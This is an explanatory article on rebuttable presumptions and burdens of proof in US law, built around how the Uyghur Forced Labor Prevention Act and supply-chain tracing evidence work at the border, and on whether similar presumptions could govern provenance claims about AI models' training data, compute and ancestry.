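# Rebuttable presumptions and supply-chain tracing as tools for governing AI model provenance

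## What are a rebuttable presumption and a provenance claim?

A rebuttable presumption is a legal rule under which a court or agency treats one fact as true once someone has shown another, unless the party it disadvantages proves otherwise. A provenance claim is a statement about where a thing came from and what went into it. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 (UFLPA) combines the two in United States customs law. Officials presume that any goods linked to China's Xinjiang region were made with forced labour, and an importer who wants them released must prove a different history for them.

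AI developers make provenance claims too. A company may say that it trained a model only on licensed text, or that it did not copy a competitor's work. Outsiders can seldom check these claims. Some AI rules and bills already contain rebuttable presumptions. Whether the customs method suits AI models depends a good deal on which kind of presumption a legislature writes and who has the records.

### Two facts, two burdens

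Under a presumption, once someone shows one fact, the law assumes another. Lawyers call the first the basic fact, which triggers the presumption, and the second the presumed fact. The standard example is mail. Under the California Evidence Code's *§ 641* (1965), if a sender shows that she correctly addressed and properly mailed a letter, it is presumed to have arrived, and she doesn't need a witness to its delivery.

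The presumption is rebuttable because the party it applies against may answer with evidence. Some statutes contain "conclusive" presumptions, which nobody may contradict, but the North Dakota Courts, in the notes to the state's evidence rules, classify these as ordinary rules of law rather than presumptions. A conclusive presumption about Xinjiang goods, for example, would be a ban on them.

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable decision-maker to find in one's favour. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince that decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A presumption always shifts the burden of production to the party it operates against. The State Bar of Michigan explains that if that party offers no evidence, the judge tells the jury that it must find the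 presumed fact true.

If the addressee instead testifies that no letter came, the two theories named after the evidence scholars Thayer and Morgan differ on what happens next.

On Thayer's view, the presumption vanishes. The court weighs the evidence as if the presumption had never existed, and the sender still has to persuade it that the letter arrived. She may well succeed, because the court can still infer arrival from the fact that posted letters tend to get there. California treats letters this way. Under *Evidence Code section 604* (1965), the court assumes the letter arrived only until the other side introduces evidence that would support a finding that it did not.

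On Morgan's view, the burden of persuasion also shifts to the addressee and stays there. The addressee must prove that the letter did not arrive, and the sender wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. *§ 606* (1965) defines this effect in California, which lists the presumptions that have it separately. One of them, in *§ 667* (1983), is that a person not heard from in five years is dead. The California Code reserves this stronger form for presumptions that serve a public policy beyond the convenience of the trial at hand, such as the validity of marriages or the stability of titles to property.

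Congress chose between the theories when it enacted Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. The Supreme Court had sent it a draft that followed Morgan's theory. The House preferred a compromise in which a presumption would remain in effect after being contradicted and would itself count as evidence. The Senate committee thought this was confused, since a presumption is a way of handling evidence and not evidence itself, and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. Congress adopted the Senate's version, so a federal presumption requires the opposing party to produce evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion.

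According to the textbook chapter *Federal Rule 301*, courts and commentators treat the result as essentially Thayer's, and the opposing party rebuts the presumption by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the other way. If a statute presumed, on these terms, that a developer had trained its model on a certain collection of pirated books, even one engineer's credible affidavit might be enough to eliminate the presumption. A writer suing the company would then have to prove what happened inside it. Under Morgan's approach, the presumption would hold until the developer's evidence convinced the court otherwise.

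However, Rule 301 does not apply where a federal statute provides otherwise, so Congress can write the stronger kind of presumption, which shifts the burden of persuasion. It did so in the UFLPA, which places that burden on the importer.

The law is less clear on how closely the trigger must be connected to the presumed fact. Two old railroad cases puzzled the committee that drafted Rule 301. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a running train as evidence of the railroad's negligence. The justices saw a rational connection between the two facts, and the railroad needed only to produce some evidence to the contrary. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made the railroad prove its own care. That case involved a collision at a level crossing, and the Court reasoned that a collision by itself does not point to negligence by anyone.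 The drafters nonetheless concluded that a legislature may put the burden of persuasion on a civil defendant, relying on a 1959 decision in which a life insurer had to prove that a death by gunshot was suicide.

### How much proof, and a false friend

The party with the burden of persuasion must also meet a standard of proof, which sets how convincing its case must be. American law has three main standards, and the U.S. Supreme Court explains their uses in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). The lowest is preponderance of the evidence, which *Supreme Court Ruling* (Campbell and Roche, 2025) defines as "more likely than not". It is the default in civil cases because it splits the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard. Courts apply it where a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in a few unusual cases, such as when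 the government seeks to revoke someone's citizenship. The highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, applies in criminal prosecutions.

Lawyers sometimes assign percentages to these standards of proof, such as just over 50, about 75, and 95 or more. The numbers only illustrate the order of the standards. "More likely than not" naturally reads as a probability, but the opinion in *E.M.D. Sales* gives no figure for any standard, and two judges who agree that evidence is "clear and convincing" may have different percentages in mind.

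The standard of proof is a separate choice from the burden of proof. California, for example, presumes that whoever holds legal title to a property also owns its full benefits, and the state's article on *Presumptions Affecting The Burden Of Proof* (2009) lets a challenger overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing proof. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the employer already had the burden of showing that its sales staff fell outside the overtime law. The employees also wanted the higher standard, partly because employers control much of the relevant evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused, observing that employers have a similar advantage in discrimination cases, where preponderance governs. AI developers nearly always have the records too, but a legislature that wants clear and convincing evidence from them will have to write that standard into the statute, as Congress did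 for importers in the UFLPA.

In export control, a "presumption of denial" is a policy under which officials start from the expectation that they will refuse a licence. It differs from a rebuttable presumption because no trigger establishes a further fact for the applicant to disprove. The applicant is asking the government to exercise its discretion in his favour. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, changed one such policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved applications to ship Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter certifies certain facts, such as sufficient supply at home. Applications without the certification stay under the old policy. The revision did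 not require any change in the chips themselves. The bureau also expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal, so a presumption of denial also works partly by discouraging applications.

### Tracing and custody

An importer who has to prove the origin of a shirt needs to trace it back through every supplier to its raw materials, with records for each step. In *Chain of custody* (2020), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes traceability, which is the ability to find out a product's history or source, from chain of custody, which is the process by which companies control materials and the information attached to them at each step of the supply chain. Good custody at each step makes it possible to trace the product later.

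Companies can keep custody more or less strictly. Take cotton from farms that an inspector has certified:

- In an identity preserved system, cotton from one source stays apart from all other cotton to the end. The buyer of a shirt can learn which farm grew it.
- In a segregated system, cotton from several certified farms may go into the same bale, but uncertified cotton may not. The buyer knows that every fibre came from a certified farm, though usually not which one.
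- In a mass balance system, certified and uncertified cotton mix and the mill keeps accounts. If 30 of the 100 tonnes it buys are certified, it may sell a corresponding share of its yarn as certified, whatever any particular reel contains.

BSI (2020), the British standards body, ranks identity preservation as the strongest of these and mass balance as the weakest. The standard has two further models: controlled blending, which mixes materials in a known proportion, and "book and claim", in which the paperwork need not follow the material. Mass balance is well enough regarded to have its own standard, ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026). But it permits commingling, the mixing of inputs of different origins until nobody can show where a given unit came from. A buyer can use it to find out how much certified cotton a mill bought, but not whether a particular shipment contains cotton the law forbids.

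Perfect custody records may lead an investigator to the right farm, but proving what happened there requires separate evidence. ISO distinguishes characteristics of a product from characteristics of its production, and lists the absence of child labour among production characteristics that normally leave no trace in the product. ISO therefore forbids companies from basing a claim about their goods on the custody standard alone.

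### Claims about models

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. During training, software produces these weights by running through examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). "Compute" usually means these chips and the infrastructure around them, and engineers measure the amount a training run uses in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

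Few developers build a model from scratch. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, starting from its current weights and changing them. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, and sometimes a small number of outputs is enough. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one.

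In the broad sense needed for a comparison with customs, model provenance is the history of a model's training data, its computation, and any earlier models it was built from. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it only for ancestry, and tests its method on 455 publicly shared models with family trees up to three generations deep. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes data provenance (where data originated) from data lineage (what people did to it afterwards), and a developer could have excellent records of one but none of the other.

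A developer might claim, "We trained this model on no pirated books." The developer holds nearly all the evidence (download logs, purchase contracts, filtering code and the dataset itself). Outsiders mostly see what the company publishes, and Bengio and colleagues report that disclosure about training data is limited and inconsistent, sometimes for the legitimate purpose of protecting trade secrets. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model can document its own additions but has to trust the original developer about the rest. Training is also an extreme form of commingling because every example adjusts the same set of weights, so a developer who wants to keep some data out has to segregate it before training begins.

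A provenance claim about compute might be "We trained this model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on chips we rented in Norway." Companies other than the developer may have records relevant to this claim. If a developer rents its computing facilities, their owner has its own reasons to record which customer used how many chips for how long. The chips' maker and distributors should know where they first sold them. But none of these companies necessarily knows what the customer was computing.

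A developer might claim about a model's weights that it trained them from scratch and that they derive from nobody else's model. Licence terms can depend on whether this is true, and so can security, since an attack that works on a parent model tends to work on its descendants. The developer has the training logs and the intermediate versions it saved. But weights, unlike cotton, are a file that can carry signs of its own ancestry, and if both the model and its suspected parent are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights, an outsider can compare the two. Many models, however, are available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a company that pays an outside vendor to fine-tune a model, cannot watch the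 training, and receives only an API. The company would like to know whether the vendor started from the model in the contract. With distillation, the evidence may be split between two parties that do not communicate, since the student's developer has the training examples and the teacher's owner, if it kept logs, has the questions that produced them.

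## How does the forced-labour presumption work at the US border?

Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made "wholly or in part" by convict, forced or indentured workers. It defines forced labour as work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. About ninety years later, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) kept that ban and added a presumption that goods from Xinjiang fall under it. Section 307 alone still governs most goods from elsewhere. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which detains and releases imports, enforces both laws.

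### Before the presumption

Under section 307 alone, CBP needs some evidence of forced labour before it can stop goods. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain Integrity* (2026) describes two levels of evidence. If CBP has reasonable suspicion that forced labour went into certain goods, it may issue a withhold release order, and the ports then detain those goods. If it has probable cause, and the Secretary of Homeland Security approves, it may issue a finding. It can then seize the goods and begin forfeiture, which transfers them to the government.

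An importer whose goods come under a withhold release order has three months to export them, destroy them, or show that they fall outside the order or were made without forced labour. After a seizure, the importer has 30 days to petition for relief. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) gives these deadlines and counts four withhold release orders in the first half of 2026, five in 2025 and two in 2024.

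Importers had to prove their case well before the UFLPA. The customs regulations, as Judge Reif (2025) described them in *Kingtom Aluminio S.R.L. v. United States*, let an importer overcome a finding with "satisfactory evidence" that no forced labour was involved. For Xinjiang, Congress allowed forced labour to be presumed from a place of origin or a company's name, without evidence about the particular goods, and required the importer's evidence to be clear and convincing.

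Whether that substitution is reasonable depends on how common forced labour is in Xinjiang and in the programmes that send its people to work elsewhere. In *Ninestar Corporation v. United States*, Judge Katzmann (2024) quotes the US government's argument. In 2020 the Chinese government reported that it had placed more than two and a half million workers at farms and factories in Xinjiang and across China. American officials, citing later research, say most of these workers belong to ethnic minorities and cannot freely refuse. The Chinese government calls such allegations lies. If the American account is right, a rule covering only factories in Xinjiang would miss many of the workers, because Chinese officials have moved them to other provinces.

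### Triggers and conditions

The presumption applies to goods mined, produced or manufactured wholly or partly in Xinjiang. It also applies to goods from any company on a government register, the UFLPA Entity List, wherever the factory is. Covington's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Strategy and Guidance Released* (2022) described both triggers on 21 June 2022, the day the law took effect.

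CBP applies the phrase "wholly or in part" to both triggers, and there is no minimum share an input must reach to count. A small quantity of Xinjiang cotton in a shirt's yarn is enough to bring the whole shirt under the presumption, even if a factory in another country spun the yarn and wove, dyed and sewed the cloth.

Once a trigger is present, CBP must presume that section 307 forbids the goods. It may make an exception only if the importer meets three conditions:

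- The importer has fully complied with the government's guidance for importers and any regulations that implement it.
- It has answered all of CBP's questions about the goods completely and substantively.
- Clear and convincing evidence shows that no forced labour went into the goods, wholly or in part.

The first two conditions concern the importer's conduct, so a company whose goods were made without forced labour can still be denied an exception because it left a question unanswered or failed to follow the guidance. CBP must report each exception to Congress within 30 days. Alvarez & Marsal's *DHS Adds 43 Entities to the UFLPA Entity List* (2026) credits this requirement with keeping exceptions rare. An official who lets in goods with an admitted link to Xinjiang has to expect questions about the decision.

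### One shipment of shirts

Suppose a company in Ohio orders 20,000 cotton shirts from a factory in Vietnam that uses yarn spun in eastern China. CBP suspects that some of the cotton grew in Xinjiang. Its current procedure for such cases is in a guide published in June 2026, which replaced one from 2022 and covers all the agency's forced-labour powers.

The guide distinguishes potential inputs from direct inputs. The Xinjiang cotton is so far a potential input, because CBP has information suggesting a link but has not confirmed one. CBP will usually detain the shirts. Under the 2022 guide, which JD Supra summarised, officials had five working days to decide once the goods were available for examination, and any shipment they had not released by then counted as detained.

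The Ohio company has 30 days to respond to the detention notice. It may ask for up to two extensions, 90 days in total, but the request must reach CBP before the first 30 days run out, and CBP may refuse. If the company does nothing, the law treats the shirts as excluded. Meanwhile, the company pays for storage, and CBP may require a bond of three times the value of the goods.

The company can export or destroy the shirts. To sell them in the United States, it must ask for one of two reviews.

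In an applicability review, the company argues that the UFLPA does not cover the shirts, perhaps because the cotton grew in Brazil and no listed company handled it at any stage. The company then has to trace the cotton back to the farm, but it does not have to prove anything about how the farm treated its workers.

In an exception review, the importer concedes the link to Xinjiang and tries to satisfy the three conditions. The question is then how the workers were treated, and the importer must answer it with clear and convincing evidence. This is the only route for an importer whose cotton was grown in Xinjiang, but an importer with good records of a non-Xinjiang origin has little reason to choose it.

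CBP's Centers of Excellence and Expertise, which specialise by industry, decide whether the presumption applies, while its Forced Labor Division decides requests for exceptions, according to Green Worldwide's *CBP Releases New Forced Labor Enforcement Guidance for Importers* (2026). Since 21 January 2026 CBP has required importers to submit both kinds of request through one online portal.

The applicability review differs from how a presumption usually works. In the posted-letter example, the sender had to show that she mailed the letter before anyone presumed that it arrived. At the port, CBP can detain the shirts on only a suspicion about the cotton's origin, and an importer that doesn't respond loses them. In practice, the importer has to disprove the trigger as well as the presumed fact, although the statute requires clear and convincing evidence only for exceptions.

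Suppose instead that CBP has information that the Chinese mill is on the Entity List. This makes the yarn a direct input, and CBP excludes the shirts, refusing them entry without detaining them first. The importer has 180 days, longer than for detained goods, to export the shirts, destroy them or file a protest (a formal objection under customs law) with its evidence. An importer that requested a review of a detention and lost can also protest the resulting exclusion.

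If CBP comes to suspect forced labour after releasing a shipment, it can order the importer to return the goods to the port. An importer that does not return them may have to pay three times their declared value.

CBP applies a parallel presumption to North Korean labour, under section 321A of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act. If North Korean nationals or citizens made any part of a product, anywhere in the world, the law presumes that their labour was forced. The presumption can therefore cover a garment from a Chinese or Russian factory because a few of the workers there are North Korean. The importer again needs clear and convincing evidence to rebut it. Since 2024 CBP has excluded these goods without first detaining them. It has never issued separate instructions for rebutting this presumption, and McAllister and colleagues note that its 2026 guide refers importers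 to the UFLPA materials as a model.

| Procedure | What CBP needs | What happens to the goods | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold release order | Reasonable suspicion of forced labour | Detention | 3 months |
| Finding | Probable cause, and the Secretary's approval | Seizure | 30 days |
| UFLPA, potential input | Information suggesting a link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Usually detention | 30 days, with possible extensions |
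| UFLPA, direct input | Information that the link exists | Exclusion | 180 days |
| North Korean labour | Identification of a shipment tied to North Korean workers | Exclusion | 180 days |

### Getting onto the Entity List

The interagency Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides which companies to list. Its other members are the US Trade Representative and the Departments of Justice, Labor, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and CBP attends as an observer. Any member may propose a company, and the members decide by majority vote. The list is often confused with the Commerce Department's "Entity List" for export controls, which is unrelated.

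The UFLPA gives four grounds for listing a company:

- It is in Xinjiang and produces goods with forced labour.
- It works with Xinjiang's government to recruit, move or receive forced labour, or to do the same with Uyghurs and other persecuted groups "out of" the region.
- It exported products to the United States that companies listed on either of the grounds above had made.
- It sources material from Xinjiang, or from those working with the region's government on labour schemes that use coercion.

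Lately, the task force has listed more companies for their sourcing than on any other ground. On 3 August 2026, DHS's *Notice Regarding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026) added 43 companies, raising the total from 144 to 187. Kelley Drye (2026) called this the largest expansion so far, and it was the first since January 2025. The task force listed 41 of the 43 for their sourcing and four for taking part in labour transfers, including two listed on both grounds. Most of the companies listed for sourcing are headquartered outside Xinjiang.

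The materials may be far removed from the finished product. Alvarez & Marsal mention titanium sponge, sugar beets, the carbon anodes that smelters use to make aluminium, and the urine of pregnant mares, from which drug companies extract oestrogens. An American importer of hormone tablets may never have considered that its supply chain could reach Xinjiang. Importers must also track changes to company names. The August notice recorded new names for two companies already on the list, and a search for the old names could miss them.

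The list reached 190 in October 2026 with three affiliated genomics companies: BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), the task force concluded that the three help Xinjiang's government run a system of mass surveillance with genetic data taken from ethnic minorities. It listed all three for working with that government to recruit or move workers, and BGI Group and BGI Genomics also for sourcing. The presumption has applied to their goods since 29 October.

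These published reasons fit the statute somewhat loosely. They describe genetic testing, while the ground that covers all three companies concerns recruiting, transporting and receiving people. ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026) carried a DHS statement connecting the two. DHS said that collecting genetic material makes it easier to monitor and repress minorities, and that forced labour is part of that repression. The task force's files may contain more direct evidence. BGI Group denies any involvement in forced labour. Ma's *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; ‘forced labor’ allegations absurd* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that MGI Tech will challenge its listing and seek removal.

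### What the government must explain

Such challenges go to the US Court of International Trade in New York. The court reviews whether the agency acted within the law, looked at the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and it overturns decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". It does not decide for itself whether a company used forced labour.

Ninestar, a Chinese maker of laser printers, was the first listed company to ask the court to suspend its listing. The task force had added it in June 2023 for working with Xinjiang's government to move workers out of the region, and the published notice gave no reason beyond the words of the statute. Ninestar sued without first applying to the task force for removal, arguing that it could hardly answer an accusation without knowing its basis. Katzmann agreed that, because the notice gave so little explanation, Ninestar did not have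 to apply first.

Katzmann nonetheless refused to suspend the listing in February 2024. During the lawsuit, the government had filed a short memorandum that was available to the task force when it voted. According to the memorandum, an informant had alleged that Ninestar obtained Uyghur workers through a third-party agency. The file also contained media reports and documents from the Chinese government and Ninestar. Katzmann held that the notice and the memorandum together explained the decision well enough. He also found that Ninestar had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling did not finally decide the case, because it was on a request for a preliminary injunction, which depends partly on who is likely to win.

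The case also produced a standard of proof for listings. Ninestar wanted the task force to show that the accusation was more likely true than not. The UFLPA does not specify a standard, so Katzmann adopted "reasonable cause", by analogy with withhold release orders. A higher standard would have made it harder to list a company under the UFLPA than to detain its goods under the older law, a strange result for a statute Congress passed to strengthen enforcement.

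Reasonable cause is a low standard, but the government still has to explain its finding. *Kingtom* concerned a finding under section 307, rather than the UFLPA, against an aluminium manufacturer in the Dominican Republic. CBP officials visited the company's factory in 2021 while investigating the evasion of import duties, and then opened an inquiry into its labour practices. In December 2024 CBP published a finding that Kingtom used forced labour. The notice repeated the language of the statute and the regulations, and CBP heavily redacted the public version of its files. In its most informative memorandum, CBP said that staff had reviewed reports from government agencies, civil society groups and the press, and had found probable cause.

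In September 2025 Reif ruled that this was inadequate and vacated (cancelled) the finding. He compared CBP's papers with the *Ninestar* memorandum, which had included a brief description of the company's alleged conduct. CBP's sealed file contained all its evidence, but Reif did not rely on that file to uphold the finding.

The government asked Reif to reconsider. He had confused two documents in his opinion, and the government argued that he should also have weighed the disruption that cancelling the finding would cause. Reif refused in December 2025, explaining that the mix-up had not affected the result and that cancellation is the normal remedy for an unlawful decision. The government could have argued for a different remedy earlier but had not.

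Under these cases, the government has to show fairly little. In *Ninestar*, a paragraph of specific allegations supported by some documents was enough, at least at that preliminary stage, and the court did not require a finding that the allegations were probably true. CBP lost in *Kingtom* because it did not publish even that much.

### Getting off the list

A listed company may apply to the task force for removal by showing that it does not meet the criteria, or no longer does. If the task force refuses, the company cannot appeal within the government, but it can apply again with new information or go to court. Judge Wang (2026) issued the first judgment on such a refusal on 14 August 2026, in *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States*.

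The task force listed Camel Group, a car battery maker, in August 2023 for working with Xinjiang's government on labour transfers, and later disclosed two pieces of evidence. One was a July 2017 announcement on the WeChat page of Toksun County, in Xinjiang. It named Camel among several companies at a "handover ceremony" for workers from Kashgar and Hotan, two areas with Uyghur majorities. The other was a 2022 report from Sheffield Hallam University, which cites the same announcement, so the two are not independent on this point.

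Camel asked to be removed that November. It sent affidavits, employee lists and corporate records to show that it had never taken part in labour transfers, and pointed out that the programme in the announcement had ended in 2019. The task force refused in July 2024, citing public information from 2017, 2023 and 2024 that the county was still running such schemes and that Camel had joined recruitment events the county sponsored. The task force concluded that this gave it "reasonable cause to believe" that Camel was working with the county to recruit people who were probably Uyghurs, Kazakhs or Kyrgyz.

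In court, Camel did not contest its original listing. It argued that the task force needed a preponderance of the evidence to justify keeping it on the list. The government was inconsistent, arguing in some passages of its brief that Camel had to show that reasonable cause no longer existed, and in others that the task force only had to show that it still did.

Wang rejected both sides' accounts. In American law, whoever wants to change the existing state of affairs generally carries the burden of proof. The task force therefore has the burden when it adds a company to the list, and reasonable cause is enough to meet it. A listed company that seeks removal then has the burden, and Wang held that it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it does not meet the criteria.

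Wang took this standard from the rule for individual shipments. Anyone who imports a listed company's goods must supply clear and convincing evidence for every shipment, however many have already passed. If the company could leave the list on weaker evidence, it could free all its goods at once more easily than an importer could free one shipment. Wang did not think Congress could have intended that.

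The argument has some force, but the statute is less clear on this point than Wang suggests. The words "clear and convincing evidence" appear in the section about exceptions for goods, and the passages she quotes set no standard for removing a company. The two inquiries also differ, as she notes elsewhere in the opinion. CBP asks whether forced labour went into a shipment's goods, while the task force asks whether a company listed on the same ground as Camel works with Xinjiang's government. These questions may not need the same standard of proof.

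Under *Ninestar* and *Camel Group* together, it is much easier for the task force to list a company than for the company to get off the list. If a company is exactly as likely as not to have been involved in labour transfers, the task force could list it, since there would be reasonable cause, but the company could not get itself removed, since it would fall far short of clear and convincing evidence. An innocent company with poor records is in much the same position, and it also has to prove that it did not cooperate with a local government.

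Camel also argued that CBP had detained and then released shipments from one of its subsidiaries, and that CBP had said in an email that the paperwork supported the claim that forced labour had not been used. CBP later put a note on file to correct the email. The release had followed an applicability review, in which nobody had examined whether forced labour was present. Wang agreed with the task force that such releases did not settle whether the company belonged on the list.

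The parties also disagreed about the words "out of". Camel said the labour-transfer ground could cover it only if it moved workers out of Xinjiang, while the evidence concerned recruitment inside the region. The government said "out of" meant "from". Wang preferred a third reading, partly because of a missing comma. In her view, the phrase applies only to moving members of persecuted groups. A company that helps the regional government recruit forced labour therefore falls under the ground wherever the workers end up and whatever their ethnicity. A company that receives Uyghurs who are not shown to be forced labourers falls under it only if they have left Xinjiang.

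Wang also allowed the task force to rely on evidence it obtained after listing Camel. She rejected a due process claim because nobody has a constitutional right to import goods. She also found no proof that a DHS adviser's role had biased the decision.

Camel won a partial victory of doubtful value. Wang sent the refusal back because the task force had been unclear about the burden of proof, and gave it 45 days to decide whether Camel's evidence was clear and convincing. She did not rule on whether there was enough evidence against Camel. Unlike Reif in *Kingtom*, she left the decision in force, reasoning that cancelling it could disrupt a policy that Congress considered very important. Camel therefore stayed on the list while the task force reconsidered, and had to meet a higher standard than the one it had asked the court to impose on the government.

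### The European alternative

The European Union has banned the products of forced labour without a presumption of this kind. From December 2027, its Forced Labour Regulation forbids companies to sell such products in the EU or export them from it, wherever they were made, including inside the EU. National authorities investigate suspected forced labour in their own countries, and the European Commission investigates cases outside the EU.

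The investigating authority has to establish that forced labour went into the product. In a preliminary stage, it asks the company what it has done to find and prevent forced labour, and it opens a full investigation only if it has a substantiated concern. The company does not have to prove its innocence, but if it refuses to provide information without good reason, the authority may decide the case on whatever other facts it can find. The 20,000 shirts could stay on sale in Germany while officials looked for proof, whereas in the United States they would be held in a warehouse while the importer looked for evidence to rebut the presumption.

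Once a product is banned, the burden of proof shifts to the company. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* explains that a company seeking to lift a ban will need evidence of an effective system for detecting forced labour, and should have tracing records ready for particular shipments. The regulation imposes an obligation of result, so a company with an exemplary programme might still lose the right to sell a product if it discovers forced labour at a supplier and fails to end it.

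The Commission's guidance is mostly about how companies should manage such risks, while CBP's is mostly about documents. Steptoe expects the American emphasis to spread as more countries adopt import bans, partly because customs officers can quickly check invoices and production records against a list but can't quickly judge the quality of a company's human rights programme. Either way, companies that sell in both markets will need to collect much the same tracing records.

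## What tracing evidence do customs authorities accept?

No fixed set of documents guarantees that CBP will release a shipment. Its June 2026 guidance (document 5560-0526, according to the law firm Linklaters in *U.S. CBP Issues Comprehensive Forced Labor Enforcement Operational Guidance*) recommends tracing records for particular industries. Green Worldwide lists twelve high-priority sectors, including cotton, tomatoes, steel and polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels.

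The Department of Homeland Security's *Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2022), the task force's enforcement strategy, explains the reasoning behind these lists. The task force updates the strategy every year, and USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025) announced a new version that August. The 2022 text lets importers use whatever records suit their business, provided they can trace the goods back to the raw materials when CBP asks. An applicability review requires only this tracing evidence, while an exception review also requires evidence about the workers.

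### A file for the shirts

Suppose the Ohio company's 20,000 shirts contain Brazilian cotton, spun in eastern China and then woven, dyed and sewn in Vietnam. The file begins with a map of the supply chain that names every company, its location and its role. The importer should also state whether each supplier makes what it sells, because a trading company may sell yarn that another company spun.

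Importers need records to support the map. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP advised importers in February 2023 to have, for each sale, the purchase order or contract, the invoice, proof of payment, and transport papers such as the bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the goods. The documents are good evidence that the yarn went from the spinner to the weaver if they show the same parties, quantities and dates.

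They don't show which cotton went into the yarn. For that, the importer needs production records that tie each factory's inputs to its outputs:

| Stage | Work done | Record linking input to output |
|---|---|---|
| Gin, Brazil | Separates fibre from seed and presses it into bales | Farm deliveries and the resulting bale numbers |
| Spinning mill, eastern China | Opens the bales, blends the cotton and spins it | Bales used for each lot of yarn |
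| Weaving mill, Vietnam | Weaves yarn into cloth | Yarn lots used for each roll |
| Dye house, Vietnam | Dyes and finishes the cloth | Rolls received and returned, with weights |
| Sewing factory, Vietnam | Cuts and sews the shirts | Rolls cut for each purchase order |

The packing list and bill of lading then connect the finished shirts to the shipment in the American port.

Uniqlo, the Japanese clothing company, lost a case in 2021 over missing production records. CBP had detained its shirts under a withhold release order against cotton from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-controlled economic and paramilitary organisation. According to Global Trade Review's *Uniqlo’s Washington spat a Xinjiang alarm bell for clothing supply chains*, the company showed that the raw cotton came from seven suppliers in Australia, Brazil and the United States, but CBP still refused to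 release the shirts. Miller & Chevalier's *CBP's Latest Forced Labor Rulings Offer Insight into Documents Needed* explains that production records for yarn and fabric were missing at several stages. Forced labour could have been used at any of those stages, regardless of where the cotton was grown.

The ruling is an imperfect guide to current practice because it predates the UFLPA, and a CBP spokesman told International Trade Today that the agency had published it prematurely. But its reasoning applies easily to the UFLPA, because if the spinning mill were listed, the Ohio company's shirts would fall under the presumption even if every fibre were Brazilian.

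### From quartz to solar panel

The polysilicon chain starts with quartzite, a rock that is mostly silicon dioxide. A smelter heats it with carbon to make silicon metal. A chemical plant turns the metal into a gas, distils out the impurities and deposits the silicon as chunks of very pure polysilicon. Another factory melts the chunks, grows a large crystal, called an ingot, and slices it into wafers. Cell makers turn the wafers into solar cells, and a module factory assembles the cells into panels.

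The importer therefore has to trace the panels back to a mine, with purchase and transport records for each sale and production records for each plant. Commingling can happen at several points. A smelter may buy quartzite from many mines, and a crystal grower may fill one crucible with polysilicon from different producers. Nobody can separate the materials after melting. A good file would show which bags of polysilicon went into which ingot, and link the ingot's number to batches of wafers and cells and finally to the serial numbers on the panels. The Department of Homeland Security recommends such unique identifiers wherever possible. It also expects a factory that mixes materials from different suppliers to have an auditable process that shows the origin of each.

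Its strategy names identity preservation and segregation as established methods of tracing. Under segregation, a factory must document that each batch is free of forced labour before mixing it with others. A mass balance system would not meet this requirement. The department also warns that goods from a factory that buys inputs from both inside and outside Xinjiang risk detention, because officials may find it hard to verify that nobody swapped or mixed them.

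Solar companies have found this difficult. *CBP Anti-Forced Labor Guidance Leaves Solar Sector Wanting* (Clark, McGuinness and Sergeyeva, 2023) describes CBP's February 2023 guidance as part of an effort to reconcile the law with the country's need for solar panels. PV Tech's *CBP denies Maxeon’s protests against detention of modules* (2025) reported that CBP had rejected protests by Maxeon, a Singapore-based manufacturer, over detained panels that reached the United States in July 2024. Maxeon planned to establish another supply chain.

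### Why files fail

McAllister and colleagues read the appendices to the 2026 guidance as making clear that affidavits, redacted records, untranslated documents and incomplete information about indirect suppliers are unlikely to satisfy CBP.

A manager at a spinning mill might swear in an affidavit that the mill used no Xinjiang cotton. But the manager wants the sale, and a CBP official at an American port has no practical way to question him. CBP can check the mill's bale lists and production logs if they exist, but an affidavit alone gives it nothing to check.

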